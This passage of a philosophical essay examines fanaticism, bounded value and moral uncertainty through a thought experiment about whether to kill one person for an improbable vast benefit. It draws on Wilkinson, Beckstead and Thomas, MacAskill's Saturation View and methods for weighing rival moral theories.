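In Remote, the loss from the killing is now 100 times the gain. A larger benefit can't change this, because success already scores almost 1. But in Sure and Likely the gain is still 10,000 times the loss. No ceiling would change the verdict in Sure, because nothing is uncertain there and saving more lives always scores higher than saving fewer. To protect Ruth in Likely, *K* would have to be below about 100, and then saving 1,000 people would be hardly any better than saving 500.

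The result in Remote also depends on *K*. If *K* were $10^{13}$, the loss from Ruth's death would be only $10^{-13}$, and the calculation would favour killing her by ten to one. It is hard to see how to choose between $10^{10}$ and $10^{13}$ except by the verdict we want about cases like Ruth's.

### Cheap atrocities

This curve has a ceiling but no floor. If we use it for losses as well as gains, a loss of $10^{12}$ lives scores about $-3 \times 10^{43}$, so even a 1 in $10^{40}$ chance of such a loss would outweigh the best possible future. Anna would resist improbable promises of vast gains but give in to improbable threats of vast losses. The obvious remedy is to mirror the curve below zero, so that the score for losses approaches −1.

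With a floor on total value, atrocities count for very little in a world that is already near it. Suppose the world already contains suffering equivalent to 10*K*, or 100 billion deaths. The curve is almost flat there, and one more death counts for about 0.00005 of its usual weight. If Anna knew she was in that world, she would still prefer saving two people to saving one, because good and bad effects there shrink together. But the floor can distort her choices when she doesn't know which world she is in. Suppose a plan would save one life if the world is in an ordinary state, and kill 20,000 people if it is already at 10*K*. If the two are equally likely, the plan has positive expected value, because those 20,000 deaths count for less than one ordinary life. At 24*K*, the remaining distance to the floor is smaller than the weight of one ordinary death, so no number of further killings could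 outweigh saving one life in an ordinary world.

A person can accept a ceiling without a floor, or set the floor much further from zero than the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical about floors, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad. But without a floor, a tiny chance of a bad enough disaster will dominate every decision.

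### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show how hard it is to avoid both extremes. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on, each swap multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket for $10^{50,000}$ years has less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and you die that night.

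Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that we must accept a reckless theory, accept a timid theory, or deny that "better than" is transitive. A *reckless* theory favours taking every trade, which amounts to fanaticism. A *timid* theory refuses some trade in which the chance falls slightly, however much larger the prize becomes. Denying transitivity lets us say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series isn't.

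For someone who maximises expected value, being timid and putting a ceiling on value are equivalent. If the devil offered lives instead of years, a person with *K* at 10 billion would take the first eleven trades, which would leave her with a 98.9 per cent chance of 100 billion lives, and refuse the twelfth. She would refuse because 100 billion lives already score 0.99995, so ten times as many aren't worth a further 0.1 per cent risk of getting nothing. She would be turning down a likely 900 billion extra lives to avoid a tiny added risk, and she would still refuse if the devil offered a trillion times as many.

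### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks every way of rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. In his example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars either on bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of one day making it possible to run infinitely many blissful minds on positronium. A total expected-welfare maximiser must fund the research even if that chance is 1 in $10^{100}$.

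Wilkinson admits that this sounds wrong, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small chances. Studies have found jurors just as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. Many people in another study thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. His arguments for fanaticism don't assume that we should maximise expected value, since that already implies fanaticism.

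The simplest resembles the devil's trades and has two premises:

1. *Minimal Trade-Offs*: there is some fraction below 1, perhaps 0.999999, by which we can always reduce the chance of a good and still improve the prospect, if we make the good large enough.
2. "Better than" is transitive.

Repeating the trade brings the chance of the payoff as close to zero as we like, so fanaticism follows. Someone who puts a ceiling on total value will reject Minimal Trade-Offs, and Wilkinson concedes that this may seem a minor drawback.

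His next argument starts with someone who prefers a guaranteed good to a tiny chance of any prize, however large. If she would give up some smaller guaranteed good for that chance, her choices depend on the scale of what is at stake. With *K* at 10 billion, a 90 per cent chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain. If both numbers are multiplied by 100 billion, the guaranteed option is better, with an expected value of 0.99995 against 0.9. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because the two choices have the same structure. Each extra dollar or apple may be worth less to us than the last, but he thinks each extra unit of moral value must always be worth one unit.

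If she wouldn't give up even the smallest certain good for a tiny chance of any prize, her choices don't depend on scale, but they are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. There must be two probabilities between that tiny chance and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial good at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of small steps would commit her to fanaticism. She might have to pass up a 1 per cent chance of saving a trillion lives for a 1.0000001 per cent chance of giving someone a pleasant minute.

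This second outcome is a problem for people who ignore small probabilities. People who believe in a ceiling face the charge about scale, and their answer depends on what they think levels off. If they accept that each extra life adds the same amount of goodness, they have to explain why a rational person would care less about later additions. If they put the ceiling on goodness itself, they can reply that the two choices differ in structure, because multiplying the lives by 100 billion doesn't multiply the goodness by 100 billion. Wilkinson assumes that it does, as any supporter of the total view would.

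### Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson puts more weight on an objection that philosophers first raised against the average view. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether she will raise or lower the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, and so partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. It seems absurd that a couple should consult an Egyptologist when deciding whether to have a child. A theory is *separable* if people and events that our choice can't affect make no difference to which option is better. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, theories face objections like this one insofar as they are not separable.

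The total view is separable, but adding a ceiling changes that. Suppose Anna is considering the offer in Remote and historians discover that the ancient world was so dreadful that the world's running total stands at −5*K* instead of zero. The world is now close to the floor, where Ruth's death costs only about $7 \times 10^{-13}$. Success would carry the world from near the floor to near the ceiling, so a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance of it is worth about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The sum now favours the killing by about three to one, although nothing about Ruth, the rich man or the research has changed. (A wonderful past would leave the verdict alone, because above zero this particular curve shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion. Most curves with a ceiling don't.)

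We might avoid this by requiring that adding the same fixed amount to every outcome never changes the ranking, a condition Wilkinson calls *Background Independence*. He argues that someone who accepts it but rejects fanaticism still has a problem when she is uncertain about the past. His argument uses *Stochastic Dominance*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

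Suppose Anna's uncertainty about ancient Egypt leaves an enormous range of possible totals, none much more likely than its neighbours. Sparing Ruth raises every possible total by one life, which slightly increases the probability of exceeding any given level. Taking the offer gives every total a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance of an enormous boost. If Anna's uncertainty has the right shape and covers something like $10^{12}$ lives, the offer increases that probability by more than sparing Ruth does, at every level up to those too high for sparing her to matter. With a large enough prize, this holds at those levels too, so Stochastic Dominance favours the killing. A ceiling on total value does not protect Ruth here, because anyone who maximises the expectation of a value curve that rises with the total obeys that principle.

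The *Indology objection* moves the uncertainty from Egypt to the Indus Valley, whose Bronze Age civilisation archaeologists know less about. Suppose Anna could spend years on excavations and learn exactly how much good and bad that civilisation contained. If she accepts Background Independence and rejects fanaticism, she knows that she will refuse the rich man's offer whatever she finds. Yet until she digs, Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to need years of research to reach a conclusion that she can already predict. Anna can avoid this by giving up Background Independence, as believers in a ceiling do, but then what she finds can change what she should do.

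### Problems for fanatics too

Beckstead and Thomas give a related argument about distant galaxies, which Russell restates. Suppose we can choose between a 99.9 per cent chance of creating nine happy lives and a 0.1 per cent chance of creating one, where the second gamble succeeds exactly when the first fails. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that one happy life will exist in a distant galaxy exactly when the first gamble succeeds. Including that life, we are choosing between a 99.9 per cent chance of ten lives and one life for certain, which is the devil's first trade. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, we must accept the trade. The same reasoning applies to later trades and so leads to fanaticism.

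Russell replies that a fanatic can't treat distant galaxies as irrelevant either. Zachary Goodsell had applied an older result about infinite gambles to population ethics, and Russell used it against the argument. Wilkinson sets out a version in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that uses the St Petersburg game with lives as prizes. In gamble H, we flip a coin and play the game if it lands heads, but get nothing if it lands tails. In gamble T, we play only if the same coin lands tails. H and T offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good.

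Now suppose that gamble H is also going on in a distant galaxy, using the same coin and the same game, and add its prize to ours:

| Total lives | H here and H far away | T here and H far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | none |
| 2 | none | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The columns continue in the same way. T is therefore better, because it replaces an even chance of nothing with an even chance of two lives. Something far away that we can't affect has broken the tie. Unrestricted Separability is therefore inconsistent with Stochastic Dominance whenever prizes can grow without limit, and the argument from distant galaxies relies on both.

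The Indology objection also applies to fanatics. Suppose there are two independent and equally good St Petersburg games. A fanatic thinks each is better than any finite number of lives for certain. Any result of the first game would be a finite number of lives, so she would prefer the second game once she learned the result, whatever it was. She can predict this preference in advance, but until she learns the result she must judge the games equally good.

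Wilkinson responds by weakening separability. He now claims only that a distant event should be irrelevant if it is statistically independent of our options. This principle doesn't apply to the case in the table above, where both galaxies use the same coin, but it still supports the argument from uncertainty about Egypt. He defends it by arguing that, whatever happened in Egypt, we face the same choice with a fixed amount added to both options. But someone who believes in a ceiling denies that adding a fixed amount leaves the choice the same. The weaker principle also supports nearly everything that expected value theory implies, so a cautious person has reason to doubt it from the start.

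Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. General principles seem to count against it, restricted versions of the same principles support it, and he finds every consistent position "very strange". This makes the verdict on Remote less damaging to total expected-welfare maximisation than it looked, because the theories that would replace it also have bizarre implications about tiny chances.

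### Rejecting fanaticism without its opposite

So far the calculation in Remote has counted only the lives that Anna saves. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the calculation should count everything in the world. Tarsney points out that people who maximise bounded value can still pursue tiny changes in probability when the future is likely to be very good.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will die out early, and otherwise $10^{16}$ people will live. Early extinction scores 0. If humanity survives, the world will be so close to its ceiling that Ruth's death subtracts practically nothing. Her death lowers the score by the usual amount only if humanity dies out, so the expected loss from killing her falls from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-13}$. The money still reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in $10^{12}$, which is worth about $10^{-12}$, so the expected gain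 from killing her is ten times the expected loss. The ceiling protects Ruth less when humanity is safer. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be ten times the gain.

We could stop this with a ceiling that the world can reach. Tarsney considers a rule that gives the maximum score to any outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long and happy lives. Above that level, further improvements make no difference to choices under risk. He finds this implausible because it would permit a gamble that was certain to turn out worse than the alternative, as long as every possible result was above that level.

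He also rejects *anti-fanaticism*, which requires us to refuse fanatical gambles, and would instead allow a rational person to have gaps in her preferences. Her choices then create preferences that she has to stick to. In the earlier example, a woman can exchange 1 percentage point of probability of utopia for an extra hour of happiness, a hundred times over. She may make the first ninety-nine trades, but each one commits her to preferring her new position to all the earlier ones, including certain utopia. Since she prefers certain utopia to certain ruin, she must refuse the hundredth trade, which would take her to certain ruin.

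This keeps her consistent, but she may already have a 99 per cent chance of ruin when she stops. Tarsney grants that accepting that much risk might be unreasonable, and says only that it isn't obviously irrational.

### The Saturation View

An ordinary ceiling seems arbitrary because nothing explains why the ten-trillionth happy life should be worth less than the first. MacAskill proposed an explanation in his April 2026 draft for Forethought, which came out of joint work with Tarsney. He compares a world of very many excellent and very different lives with one where everyone is a perfect copy of the first world's happiest person. The second world has higher total and average welfare and more equality, but MacAskill thinks the first is better because the second lacks so much that is worth having.

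The Saturation View sorts experiences into *types* by what they are like, such as their mood, content and complexity, but not by how good they are. MacAskill pictures the types as points on a colour wheel, with a light over each. A good experience sends current to the light over its own type and to the lights over similar types. Each additional unit of current adds less brightness than the last, and each light has a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. Total value has a ceiling because each region of the wheel has its own *local ceiling*.

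MacAskill illustrates this with a square grid of nine types. An experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and all the squares that touch it, and a square that receives *x* units has brightness $x/(x+1)$. Take an experience worth 3 units in the middle of the top row. It adds half a unit to each of six squares, giving each a brightness of ⅓, for a total of 2. A second identical experience raises the total only to 3, and further copies would bring it closer to 6 without ever reaching it. If the second experience is in the middle of the bottom row instead, the total is 3.5, because half of its welfare goes to squares that had received none.

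In this example, barely good and barely bad experiences belong to the central square and light only that square. Barely good experiences add less than 1 in total, however many there are, while a varied world of excellent experiences can approach 9. So no number of barely good experiences can make a world of terrible suffering better than the varied world, and the view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It also blocks the usual route to the Repugnant Conclusion, because levelling everyone down to the same low welfare destroys the variety of the excellent lives and so is no longer an improvement.

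The view avoids fanaticism because total value has a ceiling, and it gives a reason to refuse one of the devil's trades. At some point, the prize can grow tenfold only by adding near-copies of experiences that are already plentiful, and these aren't worth the extra risk.

MacAskill's version of the view would not protect Ruth in Remote. He thinks that coming close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also wants value to rise almost in a straight line until there are vast numbers of near-copies, so that the view agrees with the total view in normal circumstances. $10^{16}$ varied lives would then be nowhere near the ceiling, so the prize in Remote would count for nearly its full value, and the view would favour the killing much as the total view does. A ceiling low enough to save Ruth would also affect ordinary choices.

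Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement, objected to the assumption that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the wheel, which he considers an ad hoc way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He argued that, for all we know, there are more ways for life to be barely worth living than ways for it to be wonderful. MacAskill's draft defends the assumption in two ways. First, types only represent which kinds of variety are worth having, so our judgements about value may help decide how much of the wheel barely good experiences cover. Second, some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, can't be barely good, whereas he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only in a barely good form.

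The second defence works best if we apply the view to experiences rather than whole lives. A life of great joys and great miseries can be barely worth living overall and still include every kind of experience. MacAskill therefore accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a world of excellent ones, which he doesn't find repugnant. Applying the view to whole lives would have its own drawback, because it would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

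Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, thought the announcement understated how bad it is to give up separability. On this view, if enough similar people exist elsewhere in the universe, one more person's deep and happy life or one more person's torture makes almost no difference to total value. How much our actions matter could then depend radically on whether distant aliens have such experiences, which we can't find out. MacAskill replies in the draft that the effect is local, since the experiences of Egyptians or aliens affect the value of those we might create only if the two are very similar. If a perfect replica of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to create something new instead.

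In May 2026 MacAskill answered other objections. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had pointed out that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. This conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that what is better for everyone is better overall. MacAskill accepts the conflict, and says that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must reject that premise too. He also compares the world to a single life. Most of us wouldn't choose to repeat our best moment for ever, and we wouldn't be moved by the complaint that each of our less perfect moments could have been better. The comparison will persuade only people who already think the boundaries between persons don't matter much, and Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring those boundaries.

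Another critic worried that if the world were full of people with middling lives, the view would imply giving any spare resources to a single tycoon, because that kind of life was missing. MacAskill replied that being better off doesn't by itself make a life different in kind, although he agreed that an unequal world can be better if it is varied enough. When asked whether many kinds of torture are really worse than the same amount of one kind, he said his intuitions were mixed and the theory could treat all bad experiences as a single type.

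That change wouldn't solve the problem of how to count suffering, which he considers the strongest argument against his view. If we put a ceiling on good but let suffering add up without limit, fanaticism returns, this time about avoiding suffering. It could be better to guarantee a billion galaxies of suffering than to create a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an inconceivably small chance of also creating enough very slightly bad lives.

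If there is a limit to how much suffering can subtract from total value, as there is to how much happiness can add, further atrocities can make the world hardly any worse. Once there is enough suffering of a certain kind, it can be better to add any amount more, together with one barely good life, than to do nothing. MacAskill would set the limit on suffering astronomically low, so that this happens only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers, where he thinks our intuitions may be unreliable. But he concedes that the problem remains in principle. In his view, we have to accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or allow that some additional suffering makes the world hardly any worse.

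## Acting under uncertainty between moral theories

Every theory that could replace total expected-welfare maximisation has implications that are hard to believe, so a careful person may be unsure which theory is true. That uncertainty may be a reason to spare Ruth. Suppose Anna finds the total view more attractive than any rival, but knows that many thoughtful people reject it and regard killing Ruth as a terrible wrong. She could refuse the rich man's offer because they may be right, even if she finds no mistake in the theory or the calculation.

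The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will ease it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, the cautious choice, although she is certain that it isn't the best drug.

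Anna has no safe option like drug A, because refusing is a mistake as bad as 9,999 deaths if the total view is true. She has to compare how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Averaging over theories

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend choosing, by default, the act with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. An act's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values across theories, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. This rule treats doubts about morality much as expected-welfare maximisers treat doubts about facts.

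Take Sure, measure everything in lives, and score refusing at 0. The total view scores the killing at +9,999. Suppose Anna is only 10 per cent confident in that view, and 90 per cent confident in a theory on which the killing is, all told, as wrong as 1,000 deaths. The expected choiceworthiness of killing Ruth is

$$0.1 \times 9{,}999 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = +99.9$$

so she should kill Ruth, although she is 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. If the killing is as wrong as 2,000 deaths on the rival theory, the result is −800.1 and she should refuse.

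"All told" means after counting the patients. A threshold deontologist who would kill one person to save 1,000 already accepts the killing in Sure. For the killing to be as bad as 1,000 deaths after counting the 10,000 people it saves, the threshold must be 11,000 lives. For it to be as bad as 2,000 deaths, the threshold must be 12,000. Ruth's life therefore depends on whether the threshold is 11,000 or 12,000, a difference hardly anyone could discern.

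The more confident Anna is in the total view, the worse the killing must be on the rival theory for her to refuse. The last column gives the figures for the surgeon in Transplant, who would save a net four lives.

| Confidence in the total view | Anna refuses if the rival counts the killing as worse than | The surgeon refuses if the rival counts the killing as worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 deaths | 0.4 deaths |
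| 50% | 9,999 deaths | 4 deaths |
| 70% | 23,331 deaths | 9.3 deaths |
| 90% | 89,991 deaths | 36 deaths |

Moral uncertainty protects the surgeon's patient well. Even a surgeon who is 90 per cent sure of the total view should not kill him if, on the rival theory, killing him is as bad as 40 deaths. Moral uncertainty protects Ruth only if the rival theory is extremely strict or Anna has little confidence in the total view. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically, and "refuse, just in case" is one such lesson.

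*Externalists* such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think that Anna shouldn't be averaging, because what she ought to do depends on which moral theory is true and on her evidence about the facts, but not on her confidence in moral theories. Weatherson thinks that someone who hedges cares about rightness as such when she should care about the people involved. Harman argues that if our duties depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. If externalists are right and the total view is true, Anna ought to kill Ruth however much she doubts that view. The usual reply is that we don't know which theory is true and have to decide somehow.

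### Whether theories share a scale

The sum for Sure subtracts one theory's number from the other's, which makes sense only if both theories measure wrongness on the same scale. It is hard to see what could make breaking a constraint against killing worse, according to deontology, than 1,000 deaths are according to utilitarianism. At least one of the two theories is false, and neither includes a way to convert its numbers into the other's.

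The theories may share a unit of value. Saving a life can have the same value on the total view and a threshold view when it requires no wrongdoing, and the threshold then expresses the wrongness of killing as a number of lives. This is why the numbers for Sure look reasonable. This comparison works less well for a Kantian who thinks that lives don't add up, since she and the utilitarian have no common unit.

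MacAskill and colleagues hold that many moral theories place acts on a single scale of choiceworthiness, which is independent of any particular theory. Two theories can then agree about every act and every reason but differ in how much everything matters. One might treat killing Ruth, and every other wrong, as a thousand times more serious than the other does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't clear how we could ever get evidence for one of these theories over the other.

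When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues make each theory's influence depend only on our confidence in it. They stretch or shrink each theory's scores until all theories have the same *variance*, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. If Anna can only kill or refuse, the two scores end up equally far apart on every theory, so she chooses the option favoured by the theories in which she has more total confidence. With 10 per cent confidence in the total view, she refuses in every version of the case.

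Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this ignores how much is at stake. He imagines someone torn equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a jokey religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that tells people to take it easy. Surely she should spend much more of her money and effort on the poor than on bowling, but the method gives Dudeism equal influence.

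Equalising the spread also makes the verdict depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose Anna could also choose to kill both Ruth and ten of Ruth's neighbours, with no benefit from the extra deaths. On the theory with a threshold of 11,000 lives, this option scores −111,000, killing Ruth alone scores −1,000 and refusing scores 0. Adding the option widens that theory's range of scores so much that, after rescaling, the gap between refusing and killing Ruth is close to zero. The total view's gap remains large, because ten more deaths hardly change its scores. The average now favours killing Ruth by about twelve to one, although Anna is still 90 per cent sure that killing Ruth is wrong and no theory recommends killing the neighbours.

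### A sliver of confidence

If we keep a common scale, theories with high stakes can dominate the average. Remote has had the same expected total as Sure, but a critic can raise the prize. Bostrom's lower estimate for a humanity that spreads through space is $10^{34}$ years of life, or $10^{32}$ lives of a century each. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that many lives is worth $10^{20}$ lives. Suppose Anna is practically certain of a theory that gives future people no weight and treats killing Ruth as badly as 11,000 deaths, but has a confidence of 1 in $10^{15}$ in the total view. The total view then contributes $10^{-15} \times 10^{20}$ = 100,000 lives in favour of killing Ruth, which outweighs the 11,000 deaths against it, so killing her comes out better on average.

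This *swamping* is the counterpart, for uncertainty about morality, of fanaticism about outcomes. It can also count against killing Ruth. If Anna has any confidence in an absolutist theory on which murder is infinitely wrong, the average for killing Ruth is infinitely bad, however many people would benefit. But she may also have a little confidence in a theory on which letting humanity die out is infinitely wrong. The average for killing Ruth then combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss, so it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that, without a remedy, this problem "simply breaks" their method.

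They suggest two remedies. One is to read the absolutist as only ranking acts, not as saying how much worse one is than another. A voting rule that uses only rankings can then combine her theory with the others without being swamped by it. The other is to reconsider how the theories' scales compare. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie and has 1 per cent confidence that lying is infinitely wrong. If the absolutist and the utilitarian agree about how much a life matters, the lie is infinitely worse than the deaths. But if they agree about how much a lie matters, the absolutist is treating lives as infinitely unimportant, and the utilitarian thinks that ten lives easily outweigh the lie. Doug should lie as long as he gives this second reading at least one-99th as much confidence as he gives absolutism.

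This result is sensible for Doug but bad for Ruth. Suppose the absolutist and the utilitarian agree about how much killing her matters. On the utilitarian's theory, each patient's death matters as much as hers, so the killing has a net gain 9,999 times as large as the wrong the absolutist sees in it. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of absolutism and has as little as 1 in 10,000 confidence in this version of utilitarianism should then kill Ruth.

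### What can and can't be swamped

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define the problem in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, using the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. The left-hand room has a one-half probability of containing four people. The robot's designers give utilitarianism a weight of 99 per cent and a version of deontology 1 per cent.

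| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory with almost no weight. Szabo and colleagues call a method *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a combined weight of at most *k* that determine the ranking on their own, even if all the other theories rank the options differently. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero.

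One alternative is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a fixed share of the weight at each end, before averaging. A theory can dominate the result only if it has more than that share of the weight. With a 10 per cent trim, Anna ignores the total view when her confidence in it is 10 per cent, and refuses to kill Ruth. At 11 per cent the trim no longer removes it completely, the average score for the killing is about +210, and she kills Ruth. It seems arbitrary that such a small rise in confidence should reverse her decision.

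A second alternative is to choose the act with the highest *median* score, which is the middle score once the theories are ordered by the scores they give the act and weighted. Szabo and colleagues prove that no group of theories with less than half the weight can dominate the result, however extreme their scores. But any theory with more than half the weight decides the choice alone. Under this rule, if Anna is 51 per cent sure of the total view, she should kill Ruth even if the other 49 per cent goes to a theory that treats the killing as badly as a billion deaths. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

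MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to the charge of fanaticism is that the same problem arises in decision theory when outcomes are uncertain, and that whatever solves it there will probably also work for uncertainty between moral theories. Baker argues that the solutions don't carry over easily. A ceiling on value helps only if every theory Anna takes seriously has one. The total view has no ceiling, and her confidence in a different theory that has one doesn't change that.

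She could instead put the ceiling on choiceworthiness itself, so that scores level off at, say, +100 and −100. In Sure, both theories' scores then reach their limits, and she refuses because her 90 per cent confidence in one theory outweighs her 10 per cent confidence in the other. But this makes her ignore large differences in stakes. In Baker's example, someone has 49 per cent confidence in a theory on which one act is better by 100,000 and 51 per cent in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. With the ceiling, she follows the second theory, though she has almost as much confidence in the first, on which ten times as much is at stake.

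Anna may also be unsure whether a ceiling is the right response to moral uncertainty. If she averages over the two methods, the stakes are far higher under the one without a ceiling, so it dominates the average and the same problem arises in choosing between methods. She could insist that people ought to follow the correct method whether or not they are sure of it. That is externalism about decision theory, and she would have to explain why she isn't also an externalist about ethics.

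An agent could deal with the wizard who promises $10^{30}$ lives by ignoring theories she knows to be false, but Baker points out that neither the total view nor absolutism is known to be false. He concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness looks less plausible than methods that don't average. Someone who accepted swamping would have to make studying high-stakes theories a top priority, and Baker thinks this would lead her into comparative religion and mysticism.

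### Following one theory, or letting them bargain

The simplest alternative is to act on the theory one is most confident in. With 10 per cent confidence in the total view and 90 per cent in a single rival, Anna would spare Ruth in all three versions, however large the benefit in Remote. With 60 per cent confidence in the total view, she would kill Ruth, even if the rival counts the killing as being as bad as a million deaths. In that case, maximising expected choiceworthiness would favour sparing Ruth by a margin of about 394,000 lives.

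This rule also depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divides that confidence equally among ten varieties, at 9 per cent each, so that her favourite theory is egoism, at 10 per cent. Similarly, if Anna's 90 per cent is spread over ten slightly different theories that all forbid the killing, the total view becomes her favourite and she kills Ruth while 90 per cent sure that she mustn't. Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule but gave it up because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative on every theory the agent takes seriously.

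Choosing the act that is most likely to be permissible avoids the counting problem. Ten theories that forbid the killing count the same as one, and Anna refuses. But this rule still ignores stakes, and it can go round in circles. Suppose Anna divides her confidence equally among three theories, which rank three charities as follows:

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
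| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

She is two-thirds sure that A is better than B, so she prefers A. By the same reasoning, she prefers B to C and C to A.

Newberry and Ord propose a *moral parliament*, an idea from Bostrom. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and they bargain before voting. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a minority.

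In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her favourite theory, in which she has 40 per cent confidence, counts only human welfare and recommends the pie because she would enjoy it most. The rest of her confidence goes to theories that forbid pork, and one of these, with 10 per cent, also forbids clams. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Delegates representing these theories would probably settle on the curry, which hardly any of them would choose first but none strongly opposes.

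Ruth's case leaves less room for compromise. If the total view has ten delegates out of a hundred, they expect a 10 per cent chance of saving about 10,000 lives, so they will give up their votes only for something worth 1,000 lives. At 5,000 dollars a life, that is 5 million dollars, which Anna doesn't have, so the vote goes ahead and the other ninety delegates win. Sixty delegates would want 30 million dollars, and without it they would vote to kill Ruth. Compromise is easier in the surgeon's case, where sixty delegates expect a 60 per cent chance of saving a net four lives. That chance is worth 12,000 dollars, so the other forty can save the patient by promising them a donation of that size.

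The parliament avoids swamping because higher stakes don't give a theory more delegates. It doesn't avoid the circle of charities, since the delegates would vote for A over B, B over C and C over A. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can also approve a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. Newberry and Ord note that the problem disappears if the parliament settles a whole lifetime of choices at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

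### Dividing the money

Chappell prefers to divide resources rather than votes. On his account of *worldview diversification*, we split our money and effort among imaginary subagents, each guided by a different moral outlook, roughly in proportion to how credible we find that outlook. One subagent might focus on the distant future, another on animals, and a third on reliable ways of helping people now. If Anna gives away 10,000 dollars and is 10 per cent confident in the total view, the subagent guided by that view directs about 1,000 dollars, however large the prize in Remote becomes.

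Equal treatment of this kind can be wasteful. Suppose Anna gives 1,000 dollars a year and finds two outlooks equally credible. This year each dollar does three times its usual good at the first outlook's charity, and next year the same will be true of the second's. If she splits the money evenly each year, each charity gets the equivalent of 500 × 3 + 500 = 2,000 ordinary dollars. If she gives everything to the first charity this year and everything to the second next year, each gets the equivalent of 3,000, so taking turns is better by both outlooks' standards. She could let her subagents trade, but she would then be running a small parliament and would have to decide which choices they may bundle together.

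Chappell admits that the shares are somewhat arbitrary and doesn't claim that the split is optimal. He bases the shares on credibility alone because he isn't sure how to account for stakes without bringing swamping back. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness may also spread her money, since the first million dollars given to a cause often does more good than the tenth. That is a reason for large foundations to diversify, but not for most individual donors, whose gifts are too small to change what the next dollar achieves.

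### The train to crazy town

Chappell's proposal is a response to a worry that the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared to riding a *train to crazy town*. Each stop is a stranger conclusion about how to do the most good, and most passengers want to get off before the end. The difficulty is to find a principled reason for getting off at one stop instead of the one before or after. An argument that Cowen published in 1996 suggests that there isn't one:

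1. Take two options, A and B, where A is better in every respect except perhaps welfare.
2. Keep adding welfare to B and leave everything else as it is.
3. Either B eventually becomes better than A, so that welfare can outweigh everything else, or each addition counts for less and less and no amount is ever enough.

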